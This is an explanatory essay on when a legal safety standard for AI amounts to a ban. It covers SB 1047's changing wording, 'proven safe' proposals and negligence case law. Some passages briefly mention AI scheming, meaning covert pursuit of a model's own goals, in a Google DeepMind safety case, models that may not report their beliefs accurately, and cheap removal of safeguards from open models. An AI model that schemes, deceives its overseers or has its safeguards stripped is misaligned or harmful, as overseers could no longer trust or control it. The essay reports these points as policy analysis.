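# Reasonable care, reasonable assurance, substantial evidence and demonstrated safety: when does a legal standard for AI amount to a ban?

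## What a safety standard asks for, and the charge that it can be a hidden ban

Laws on dangerous products differ in how much they require a maker to do, or to show, about safety. Four terms matter most in the American debate over artificial intelligence (AI). Reasonable care, the standard of ordinary negligence law, requires the precautions that a reasonable person or firm would take in the same situation. Reasonable assurance of adequate protection, the test for licensing a US nuclear plant, requires the regulator to have justified confidence, short of certainty, that the plant protects the public adequately. In drug law, substantial evidence means the kind of studies a company needs to show that a drug works, though courts that review agencies use the term in another sense. Demonstrated safety is a label for rules that forbid an activity until somebody has shown that the activity, or some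 way of doing it, is safe.

These standards can't be ranked on a single scale from mild to severe, because they apply to different things. Reasonable care concerns conduct, and a firm that takes every sensible precaution can still sell something that kills people. Substantial evidence concerns the studies in a file. The nuclear formula and demonstrated safety both concern a result, but they require different degrees of certainty about it. So "stricter" has no clear meaning until one knows the rest of the rule, which is one reason people argued so hard over the wording of SB 1047, the California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

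The wording became a federal question in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order under which new AI models would be released only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). The FDA (Food and Drug Administration) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. The order President Trump signed on 2 June was much milder. It asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review their models and imposes no mandatory licensing, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). On 4 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme technological risks, proposed legislation called the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. The proposal starts from the observation that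 no federal law requires a risk evaluation before release.

### The charge

If a law forbids the release of any model that its developer has not shown to be safe, and nobody currently knows how to show this, then the law forbids every release, even if it isn't called a ban. This argument against "proven safe" rules is valid, so the dispute is over whether such a rule really requires developers to show safety in that strong sense, and whether it's true that nobody can.

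Wasil and colleagues developed a version of such a rule in *Affirmative safety* (2024). A regulator picks the categories of risk and an acceptable level for each, and a developer may go ahead only after presenting evidence that it keeps the risks below those levels. Their sample figures are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They offer these numbers only as illustrations and don't specify a period or unit, although a limit of 1 in 100,000 per model differs greatly from one of 1 in 100,000 per year for a whole industry.

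The evidence could come from a model's behaviour under test, from study of its internals, or from the way the developer built it. Wasil and colleagues would also look at the company's information security, safety culture and emergency plans. They take the approach from older hazardous industries such as nuclear power, where a reactor design must be shown to have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. But they acknowledge that little of this evidence existed for AI when they wrote. Models were highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, meaning inputs designed to make them misbehave. Interpretability research, which tries to read a model's internal workings, had not yet produced a finding that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Nobody knew how to guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately. A critic could take the second supposition almost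 directly from the paper.

One critic did make the charge, in an online forum discussion of a post with the same idea. The post argued that developers should have to produce evidence of safety, instead of outside evaluators having to find evidence of danger, and its author spoke of a threshold like "beyond a reasonable doubt". The critic replied that the obvious reading was a ban on all AI development, since nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. The author thought that requiring evidence of safety was quite different from banning AI development. Another participant agreed with the author about the norm but preferred the term "burden of evidence". This participant expected that in practice a developer would report that it had put a certain amount of effort into red teaming (having people attack the model to find its faults) and had found no problems, and that "proof" would probably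 never be the right word.

Requiring evidence of safety rather than proof keeps the rule from being a ban. The critic's stronger point is that a loosely enforced rule might let through any company that can file six thousand pages with a government bureau, or prove something narrow, such as that its model never produces a racial slur. Models would then be released under a rule that had little to do with whether they were safe. A defender of the rule therefore has to name evidence that developers can obtain and that would help a regulator judge whether a model is safe. The post's author admitted to having no concrete answer yet, and wanted caution to prevail until companies could provide one.

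Milder wording does not end the dispute. New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, forbade release only where safeguards could not prevent an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law, objected in the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* that developers would have to assess speculative uses by third parties, with no criteria for what an appropriate safeguard is. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called a draft duty to reduce risks "as far as possible" unworkable, especially if read narrowly. The text of the American order of June 2026 contains no licensing, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that the order amounts to involuntary licensing and that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must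 do to pass. If people can bring much the same charge against "proven safe", "unreasonable risk" and a voluntary programme, the wording of a standard is probably only part of the reason it is called a ban.

### The five parts of a standard

Any safety standard determines, openly or by default, what must be true, who bears the burden of proof, how strong the evidence must be, who judges it, and when.

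A safety standard may require that the product does no harm, that the public has adequate protection, that the maker took reasonable precautions, or that the benefits exceed the risks. A chemotherapy drug harms nearly every patient who takes it, so it fails a no-harm test, but for many patients its benefits easily exceed its risks.

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, the parents of Brian Schaffer, a Maryland boy with learning disabilities, rejected the school district's plan for him and asked it to pay for a private school. An administrative judge put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court held that the burden lay with the district, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents,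 because by default it falls on whoever seeks relief. Writing for the Court, O'Connor (2005) added that very few cases are so evenly balanced. That may well be true of school placements, but evidence about a new technology whose worst failures have not happened yet will more often be inconclusive, so the burden matters much more.

O'Connor also distinguished this burden, which lawyers call the burden of persuasion, from the burden of production, the duty to come forward with evidence. The forum participant's "burden of evidence" resembles the burden of production. A law could place only that second burden on developers. They would have to hand over their test results, but the government would lose if those results left the danger in doubt.

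How convincing the evidence must be is the standard of proof. American courts use three levels: more likely than not for ordinary lawsuits over money, beyond a reasonable doubt for crimes, and "clear and convincing" evidence in between. Burger (1979), in *Addington v. Texas*, treated the choice among them as a way to divide the risk of error between the two sides. Texas wanted to commit Frank O'Neal Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely, and he argued that the state should have to meet the criminal standard. The Supreme Court refused. Psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain, Burger wrote, that there was a serious question whether a state "could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt" that a person is both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous, and the criminal standard could therefore keep many patients from care they badly needed. The Court chose the middle level. (Burger conceded that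 no studies directly showed how jurors understand the three formulas, but he held that the choice still mattered.)

This is the hidden-ban argument in another setting, and the Court accepted it. A standard of proof that can't be met prevents whichever side carries the burden from acting. Here the burden was on Texas, which had to prove danger before it could confine a man, whereas under affirmative safety a company has to prove that danger is low before it can release a model.

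Approval rules can block a product before release, whereas liability applies only after harm. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines the FDA's method, approval regulation, as compulsory testing plus a veto. The regulator requires experiments and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Because the regulator probably sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself, the firm tests more than it otherwise would. Approval regulation works for drugs partly because regulators mostly know which injuries to look for (liver damage is the standard example) and trials are usually large enough to count them. Carpenter and Ezell see a weak fit with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, because its harms are deeply uncertain.

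It also matters who decides. Castro (2026) warns in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that once release depends on government permission, technical decisions become political ones. A draft bill from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, takes nearly the opposite approach to Hassett's. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington could halt a model only over an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Where an agency decides first, the standard of review governs how closely a court checks its work. A deferential court asks only whether a reasonable person could have reached the agency's conclusion. When evidence is thin, a reasonable person could often either approve or refuse a model, so the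 agency in effect has the last word on how much evidence is enough.

### One battery under six rules

Suppose a company wants to sell a home battery with a new chemistry. It has run 3,000 of these batteries for a year without a fire. It has also crushed and overheated single cells in a laboratory, though engineers disagree about how much those tests show. The law lets the company sell the battery only after it has shown an agency, with 95% confidence, that each battery's chance of fire is below 1 in 2,000 per year.

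If *n* battery-years pass without a fire, someone who began with no view about the fire rate can be 1 − e^(−*rn*) confident that the true rate is below *r*. Here *rn* is 3,000 ÷ 2,000, or 1.5, which gives about 78%. The agency disregards the laboratory tests and refuses permission, and a deferential court upholds the refusal. The next examples change one part of the rule at a time and keep the batteries the same.

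| Part changed | New rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true | The fire rate is below 1 in 1,000 | Confidence reaches 95% and the agency approves |
| Burden of proof | The agency must show that the rate is above 1 in 2,000 | With no fires to point to, it cannot, and sales begin |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | 78% is enough and the agency approves |
| Timing | A court judges the company only after a fire | Sales begin at once |
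| Who decides | A court weighs all the evidence afresh | A judge who trusts the laboratory tests orders approval |

Lower thresholds require much more evidence. To show a fire rate below 1 in 100,000 per year with 95% confidence, the company would need about 300,000 battery-years without a fire, which is expensive but imaginable. Nobody can run 300,000 independent trials of whether an AI model causes a global catastrophe, so a developer facing the sample thresholds in *Affirmative safety* would have to argue from what the model can do and how it works, and somebody would have to judge whether the argument was sound.

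### Three meanings of "ban"

Critics use the word "ban" for three different situations. In the most extreme one, nobody could satisfy the standard even in principle, and the only remedy is to redraft the law. An example is a standard that requires a developer to guarantee that a general-purpose model will never contribute to any harm. A manufacturer could not guarantee that even for a kitchen knife. Criminal law does not require such a guarantee either. As Burger pointed out, a state that had to guarantee error-free convictions would have to prove guilt beyond all doubt, rather than beyond a reasonable doubt.

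More often the complaint is that today's evidence falls short. The result is a de facto moratorium, in which development halts because nobody can currently meet the law's conditions, even though the law isn't written as a ban. Whether a standard has this effect depends on the date and on the exact claim a developer has to support. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its tests had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's thresholds for dangerous knowledge of weapons, but Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would. It released the model with stronger safeguards. A rule requiring proof that the model lacked the capability would have stopped that release, but one requiring adequate safeguards might not have.

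Narrow claims are also easier to support than broad ones. Google DeepMind has published a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It argues that scheming by the company's AI (covert pursuit of the AI's own goals) could not cause severe harm in any deployment inside Google. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that this does little for an outside customer, who acquires the model without Google's oversight. According to the paper, there was no known safety case claiming that a model could do no harm in any setting because it was aligned (had the aims its makers intended). A law requiring that claim in August 2026 would therefore have been a moratorium.

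Research can end a moratorium, and some supporters of shifting the burden of proof would accept one in the meantime. Legislators who want a permanent prohibition can write one explicitly. The Future of Life Institute asks for independent testing before use or deployment and, separately, for an outright ban on the most dangerous systems.

In the remaining sense of "ban", firms can meet the standard, but only a few can afford to. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to absorb the costs of compliance before release much more easily than startups would. Castro also worries about delay. He puts the federal safety review of a new aircraft at five to nine years, while AI companies often measure their development cycles in months. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that sharing a risk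 assessment with the government before a large training run would not add a significant burden, because companies already plan and check such expensive runs carefully.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. A company that can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for the paperwork, though a startup that hopes to train its first large model next year perhaps cannot. A review that outlasts the product, however, hurts rich firms too. A rule that left three companies in the market would seriously harm competition, but AI models would still come out. Shared testing facilities or a later starting date for small firms would reduce the harm to competition.

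## One California bill under three wordings: SB 1047 in 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. During that time, the bill's main safety test changed twice. A developer first had to be able to "reasonably exclude" certain dangers, then to provide "reasonable assurance" against them, and finally to take "reasonable care" to avoid them. The dangers, which the bill called critical harms, changed little. They were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or destruction on that scale by a model acting largely on its own. Because the technology, state and year were also the same, the three versions look like an experiment on wording.

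### February: a strict test, but only for an exemption

The bill as introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and others of similar ability. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for later changes to the model by other people. A hazardous capability was any ability that would make a critical harm much easier to cause, even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) to bring it out.

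This determination was the condition for an exemption. Had it been the condition for releasing a model, it would have come close to a moratorium at the frontier. A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that couldn't make it could still train the model if it protected the model from theft, kept the ability to shut it down, followed official guidance and industry best practice, and wrote a safety and security protocol setting out its tests and safeguards. It could also release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless there remained an "unreasonable risk" that somebody could use it to cause a critical harm. One way to qualify for the exemption was to show that a model would perform worse than another that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, so the exemption mainly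 suited models behind the frontier.

The strict wording did apply to frontier developers in one requirement. Their protocols had to identify test results that would be enough to reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, though developers didn't have to obtain those results. If no results could have been enough, no developer could have written a compliant protocol, and the February draft would have blocked frontier training after all.

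A developer without the exemption also had to send a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, an annual certificate describing the model's hazardous capabilities and the risk that the protocol would fail to contain them. The state's Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones, even if the violation had hurt no one. A court could order the developer to delete the model in response to harm or an imminent threat.

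The April amendments in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and changed "require" to "authorize", but kept the same test.

### June: milder words, firmer duties

By 5 June, the bill's wording had changed from "reasonably exclude the possibility" to "provide reasonable assurance", and under a new clause, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Unlike nuclear licensing, the bill let a developer go ahead without an agency first finding the assurance good enough.

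The same amendments limited the bill to models whose training used more than $100 million of computing power. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and supported the bill, thought this change was far more important than the new assurance language. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, he wrote that the cost threshold had severely weakened the bill, but he treated the assurance language as a clarification of what the bill had meant all along, to be read in a "properly exasperated tone".

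Two weeks later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rebuilt the duties around the new phrase. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained of a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer had to train a model to test it, yet couldn't train it until it had determined that the model was safe. In fact, a developer could decline the exemption, train under the ordinary duties, and test for the exemption afterwards. But the committee agreed in *SB 1047* (2024) that it was confusing to ask for a judgement about a model that did not yet exist, and it saw little sense in fully exempting some very large models from the bill, so it abolished the exemption.

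The amended bill required every developer of a covered model to have a protocol that, if followed, gave reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Earlier drafts had required developers only to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed such a risk. The committee consulted a dictionary, decided that "refrain" arguably meant no more than trying not to, and replaced it with a plain prohibition. From 2028, a developer would also have needed a certificate from an accredited private auditor before release.

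So the bill's duties became firmer, at least for the few companies it still covered, even though its wording about confidence became milder. The committee denied that the result was a ban or a licensing regime, and described it as basic risk assessment plus a prohibition for extreme cases. That description fits the bill's first years well but fits 2028 less well, because a certificate that a company must have before releasing a product works much like a licence, even if a private auditor issues it.

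### August: from assurance to care

The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers to have a protocol that would satisfy their duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It listed four considerations for courts to treat as "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks. Most of these closely resembled factors that the February draft had directed the Frontier Model Division to weigh when drafting model jury instructions.

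Nathan Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He wrote that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers could not foresee every potential harm, which is close to what the critics had been saying. A developer can still take care when it can't foresee the harms, but it may be unable to give an honest assurance.

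The August amendments kept the bill's separate prohibition on release, which doesn't mention care. The June version barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The August version changed this to "will cause or materially enable." Since a capable model can contribute to many things, this edit may have mattered as much as the better-known change to "reasonable care." Because the bill was vetoed, no court had to decide whether a developer would have violated the prohibition if it took every reasonable precaution but was wrong about its model.

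| | February | June | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety | Reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Who had to meet it | Developers that wanted the exemption | All covered developers | All covered developers |
| What a developer attested | The basis for the exemption, under penalty of perjury, or else an annual certificate of compliance | Compliance, every year, under penalty of perjury | Compliance, every year, in a signed statement with no new criminal penalty |
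| Who received it | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General |
| Outside audit | Optional | Certificate needed before release from 2028 | Annual audit from 2026, no certificate needed before release |
| Fines | Up to 10% of the model's cost, then 30%, without any harm | The same | Up to 10% of the computing cost, then 30%, only after harm or imminent risk |

### What the critics said nobody could do

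In Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), Dean Ball, a fellow at George Mason University, objected that the early drafts would require developers to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that a general-purpose tool had no hazardous capability. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had faced jail for failing to guarantee that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) likewise objected that developers would have to guarantee against misuse before training began. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, went further in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, arguing that a developer would have to imagine every harmful use of every app that anyone might build on its model, and could face a perjury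 charge if it failed.

Wiener replied that perjury requires a lie. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury", he wrote, and neither are wrong predictions about how a model will perform. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) quotes his reply and also addresses the word "guarantee". A group of Caltech researchers had written that the confidence the bill required was "virtually impossible" to reach. Brookings agreed that nobody could rule out every harmful use, but pointed out that the bill already contained the sentence about full and practical certainty when the Caltech letter appeared. Both replies are right, because no draft required developers to guarantee that a model was harmless before releasing it, and none made honest error a crime.

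The critics had a better argument, though, which does not depend on the word "guarantee" but on the difficulty of testing. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but testers who find nothing may have asked in the wrong way. Brookings conceded that the abilities of frontier models are hard to draw out fully and that good practice was still developing. House Science Committee Democrats told the Speaker of the California Assembly that the benchmarks and evaluations the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped", and that the evidence for such a restrictive law was lacking.

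Later modification makes the difficulty worse, and the most damaging figures come from the Assembly committee that defended the bill. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for its model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing power that brought a model under the bill. The committee noted that, according to leaked and perhaps unreliable specifications, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads), while OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000, about one 65-millionth as many. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a range, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." Its remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division revise the threshold from 2027.

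In an open release, a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to copy and alter, and cannot recall them. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the duty to be able to shut a model down would therefore kill open-source AI. The drafters gave way, and the final text required this ability only for copies that the developer controls. Mowshowitz considered this a special favour to open models, since the copies that nobody can shut down may be the dangerous ones. But the prohibition on release still took account of modified copies. Brookings reported that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and accepted that a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model without restriction. Under any of the three wordings, a company whose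 safety argument rested on its safeguards would have had trouble defending an open release, and much more trouble than a company whose model had no dangerous abilities to unlock.

The reasonable care standard addresses part of this argument. Under the August duties, a developer that had tried cheap fine-tuning on its own model, tested the results as well as anyone knew how, and still missed something would have had a good defence. Under the June draft, the quality of its effort would not by itself have provided reasonable assurance. But the new wording could not make the testing more informative.

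### Who moved after August

Anthropic had told the legislature that it would support the bill if it was amended, and SC Media reported that Wiener made some of the August changes at the company's request. On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though the company wasn't certain.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the amendments "window dressing" that did not address the real criticisms. His firm had already told Wiener, in reply to a letter from him, that the bill would miss its goals and drive away investment. On 15 August, the day the amendments came out, eight members of California's delegation in Congress wrote to Newsom that the requirements were premature without a standard safety framework for AI. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball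 complained that "murky compliance standards" remained and that the Frontier Model Division still existed "in all but name", because a state board could still issue guidelines that companies would eventually treat as rules.

NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) acknowledged that the amendments were made in good faith and that the test was now reasonable care, but it still opposed the bill for regulating the development of models instead of their misuse. That objection applies under any standard of care, so the long argument over "assurance" was irrelevant to people who held it. The letter also repeated the congressional complaint that it is difficult or impossible to "certify certain outcomes", although a duty of care doesn't require that.

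We can't tell from this episode whether the change of wording won over Anthropic, because too much else changed on the same day. The August amendments also removed the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division, limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it, dropped the rules on uniform pricing, freed anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning from the bill's duties as a developer, and let developers specify their tests before release instead of before training. Brookings considered the limit on enforcement the most significant amendment and reported that Anthropic had requested it. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz put the move from assurance to care among the biggest practical changes and wrote that under the new standard no one ever has to "prove" anything. But he listed it alongside the new limits on liability and penalties, so his account doesn't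 isolate the effect of the wording either.

Suppose a company has spent $150 million on computing power to train a model. Its tests are as good as anyone's and have found nothing alarming, but specialists disagree about whether cheap fine-tuning could make the model useful for creating a pathogen. Under the June draft, that disagreement might well prevent the company from showing reasonable assurance, and the Attorney General could seek a fine of $15 million or more even though nothing had gone wrong. Under the August text, the company has probably taken reasonable care, and it faces no fine unless there is harm or an imminent risk of it.

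With June's wording and August's enforcement, the company's protocol would still be doubtful, but the company could not be fined unless harm had occurred or was imminent. The Attorney General could still ask for an injunction, which Calvin expected courts to grant only against conduct that threatened irreparable injury. With August's wording and June's enforcement, this careful company would be safe, but a careless rival could be fined before its model hurt anyone. For a company deciding whether to release a model, the limit on fines could therefore matter more than the choice between assurance and care. In either case, the Attorney General, as the side asking for relief, would ordinarily have had to persuade the court.

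### The veto

Newsom's reasons for the veto had little to do with any of this. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the key question was whether the threshold for regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computation behind a model, or on the system's actual risks. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, and he wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences. But he refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", in a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes at length.

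Both objections would have applied equally to the February draft. Newsom objected in part to the $100 million threshold, which kept small companies out of the bill and which Mowshowitz had regretted in June. Softening the safety test could not have met that complaint. Newsom then convened a group of experts. Their June 2025 report shaped Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure.

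## Reasonable care in negligence law

The "reasonable care" standard that California's legislators chose for SB 1047 in August 2024 comes from negligence law, which makes careless people pay for the harm they cause. A plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them an injury. Statutes rarely spell out what care requires, so judges and juries decide case by case, usually after an accident.

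### Weighing a precaution against the harm it prevents

The best-known method for judging reasonable care comes from the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a tug was moving barges around a crowded Manhattan pier. Two men from the tug adjusted the ropes holding the *Anna C*, a barge full of flour, and did it badly. Six barges drifted off, a tanker's propeller tore a hole in the *Anna C*, and she sank. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too.

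Judge Learned Hand found no general rule in the earlier cases about absent attendants. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P × L. Hand did not put numbers into this formula. He observed that wartime traffic made accidents more likely and that an attendant can't be confined to a barge as if it were a prison. He held only that somebody should have been aboard during working hours in daylight. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

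For an AI developer, the useful version of the test compares the cost of a safeguard with the reduction in expected loss that it buys. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of causing a $10 billion loss, and a $5 million safeguard would lower that chance to 0.1%. The expected loss that the safeguard averts is

(0.002 − 0.001) × $10 billion = $10 million,

which is twice what it costs, so leaving it out is negligent. Now suppose a second safeguard would cost $15 million and halve the remaining risk. It would avert only $5 million, and the developer may reasonably decline it. The developer has then taken reasonable care while releasing a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. That is a hundred times the sample limit for AI-enabled biological weapons in *Affirmative safety*. If the disaster happens, the developer owes its victims nothing in negligence.

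This calculation depends on probabilities that are hard to establish. The first safeguard is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. If the company's experts testify that it would have lowered the chance from 0.02% to 0.01%, then by their estimate it averts only $1 million in expected harm and the company was right to skip it. The event is too rare for any practical series of tests to settle which estimate is correct. Judges seldom ask juries to do this arithmetic, so the outcome of a trial would more likely depend on whether the company ignored a warning or skipped a test that its own staff had recommended.

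In principle, Hand's formula could forbid a release altogether, because withholding a model is also a precaution, and its cost is what the model would have been worth. If a model is worth $2 billion and has a 30% chance of causing a $10 billion loss that no safeguard can reduce, releasing it is negligent under the formula. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favours holding AI companies liable, doubts that courts would go this far. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he points out that after a road accident, courts don't ask whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians, or whether the driver of an SUV should have bought a lighter car. They ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether AI companies used well-established safety practices, and not to question the decision to build the system.

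### When a whole industry lags

Hand left open whether the *Anna C* needed an attendant at night, and thought the harbour's custom might properly decide it. Fifteen years earlier, he had held that custom does not conclusively determine what reasonable care requires.

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio. With one, their masters would have heard an evening forecast of stronger winds in time to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, where four other tows had gone after a milder forecast that morning. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held the tugs' owner liable because a good radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, even though the owner could say that most of the business had not adopted them. He wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the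 adoption of new and available devices".

Hand wrote that there was no custom at all about radios, since some tugs had them and some didn't. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) therefore overstates it a little in describing going without a radio as common practice at the time. The lack of a custom also means that Hand's famous remark went further than the case required. He needed only the narrower point that when some firms have thought a device necessary, a court can conclude that they were right and the others too slack.

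One frontier developer's precautions could matter a great deal in a negligence case against another, because there are so few of them. Suppose one company screens conversations for help with making pathogens and its four rivals don't. Someone injured with the help of a rival's model can cite the first company's screening as proof that the precaution was available and affordable. The rival can answer that it did what most of the industry does, which is evidence of care, but the jury can reject that argument. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards may already carry legal weight for the same reason. A developer that ignores the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, may have to explain to a jury why a reasonable company would have done the same.

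### Why the duty seldom stops a release

People can sue for damages only after an injury, so a developer that owes only a duty of care can release a model without anyone's permission, even if its safety plan is poor.

The injured party then has to prove the case. In *Commercial Corp. v. N. Y. Barge Corp*, a 1941 case about lost cargo, the party that had entrusted its goods to a barge had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the barge was unseaworthy. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this burden does not shift as the evidence comes in. For AI, the developer holds most of the evidence, and Kierans and colleagues warn that secrecy about testing and safety measures makes liability hard to establish.

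A contract can reverse the burden of proof, which makes reasonable care much more demanding. The barges in *The T.J. Hooper* leaked, and their pumps failed. The barge owner's contracts excused it if it had taken "reasonable means" to make the barges seaworthy, but it had to prove that it had done so. Hand held it liable to the owners of the coal because the record did not affirmatively show diligent inspection. In an ordinary negligence suit, the coal's owners would have had to prove that the barge owner had been careless.

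Causation narrows liability further. In *Carroll Towing*, the attendant's absence reduced the barge owner's compensation for the sinking, because an attendant would have called for the pumps. It did not reduce the compensation for the collision, because Hand thought the men adjusting the ropes would have ignored any protest from the attendant, so the barges would have drifted off anyway. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack would similarly have to show that the missing safeguard would probably have stopped this attacker, who might have switched to another company's model.

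### What courts have said about AI developers

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the claims go forward, including negligence, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had used reasonable care.

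A Georgia judge did reach that question in a much smaller dispute. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it produced a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled against him, finding neither negligence nor actual malice, the ABA Journal reported.

Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, since it knew ChatGPT would make such errors. Cason replied that any developer operating a language model would then be liable for every mistake, "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". "That is not a negligence standard", she wrote in the order, which Goldman quotes at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. In effect, she rejected this reading of reasonable care because it would have worked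 like a ban.

Walters also lost on the evidence. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors. Goldman, a law professor who thought the lawsuit was terrible, still saw a difficulty, because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard. It will probably always meet that standard, but smaller developers may not. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, Walters could have argued that the whole industry lagged behind, but he would have needed an expert to say what it should have been doing.

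This is one trial court's ruling in a defamation case, and Cason also rejected the claim because the journalist had not believed the false statement and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

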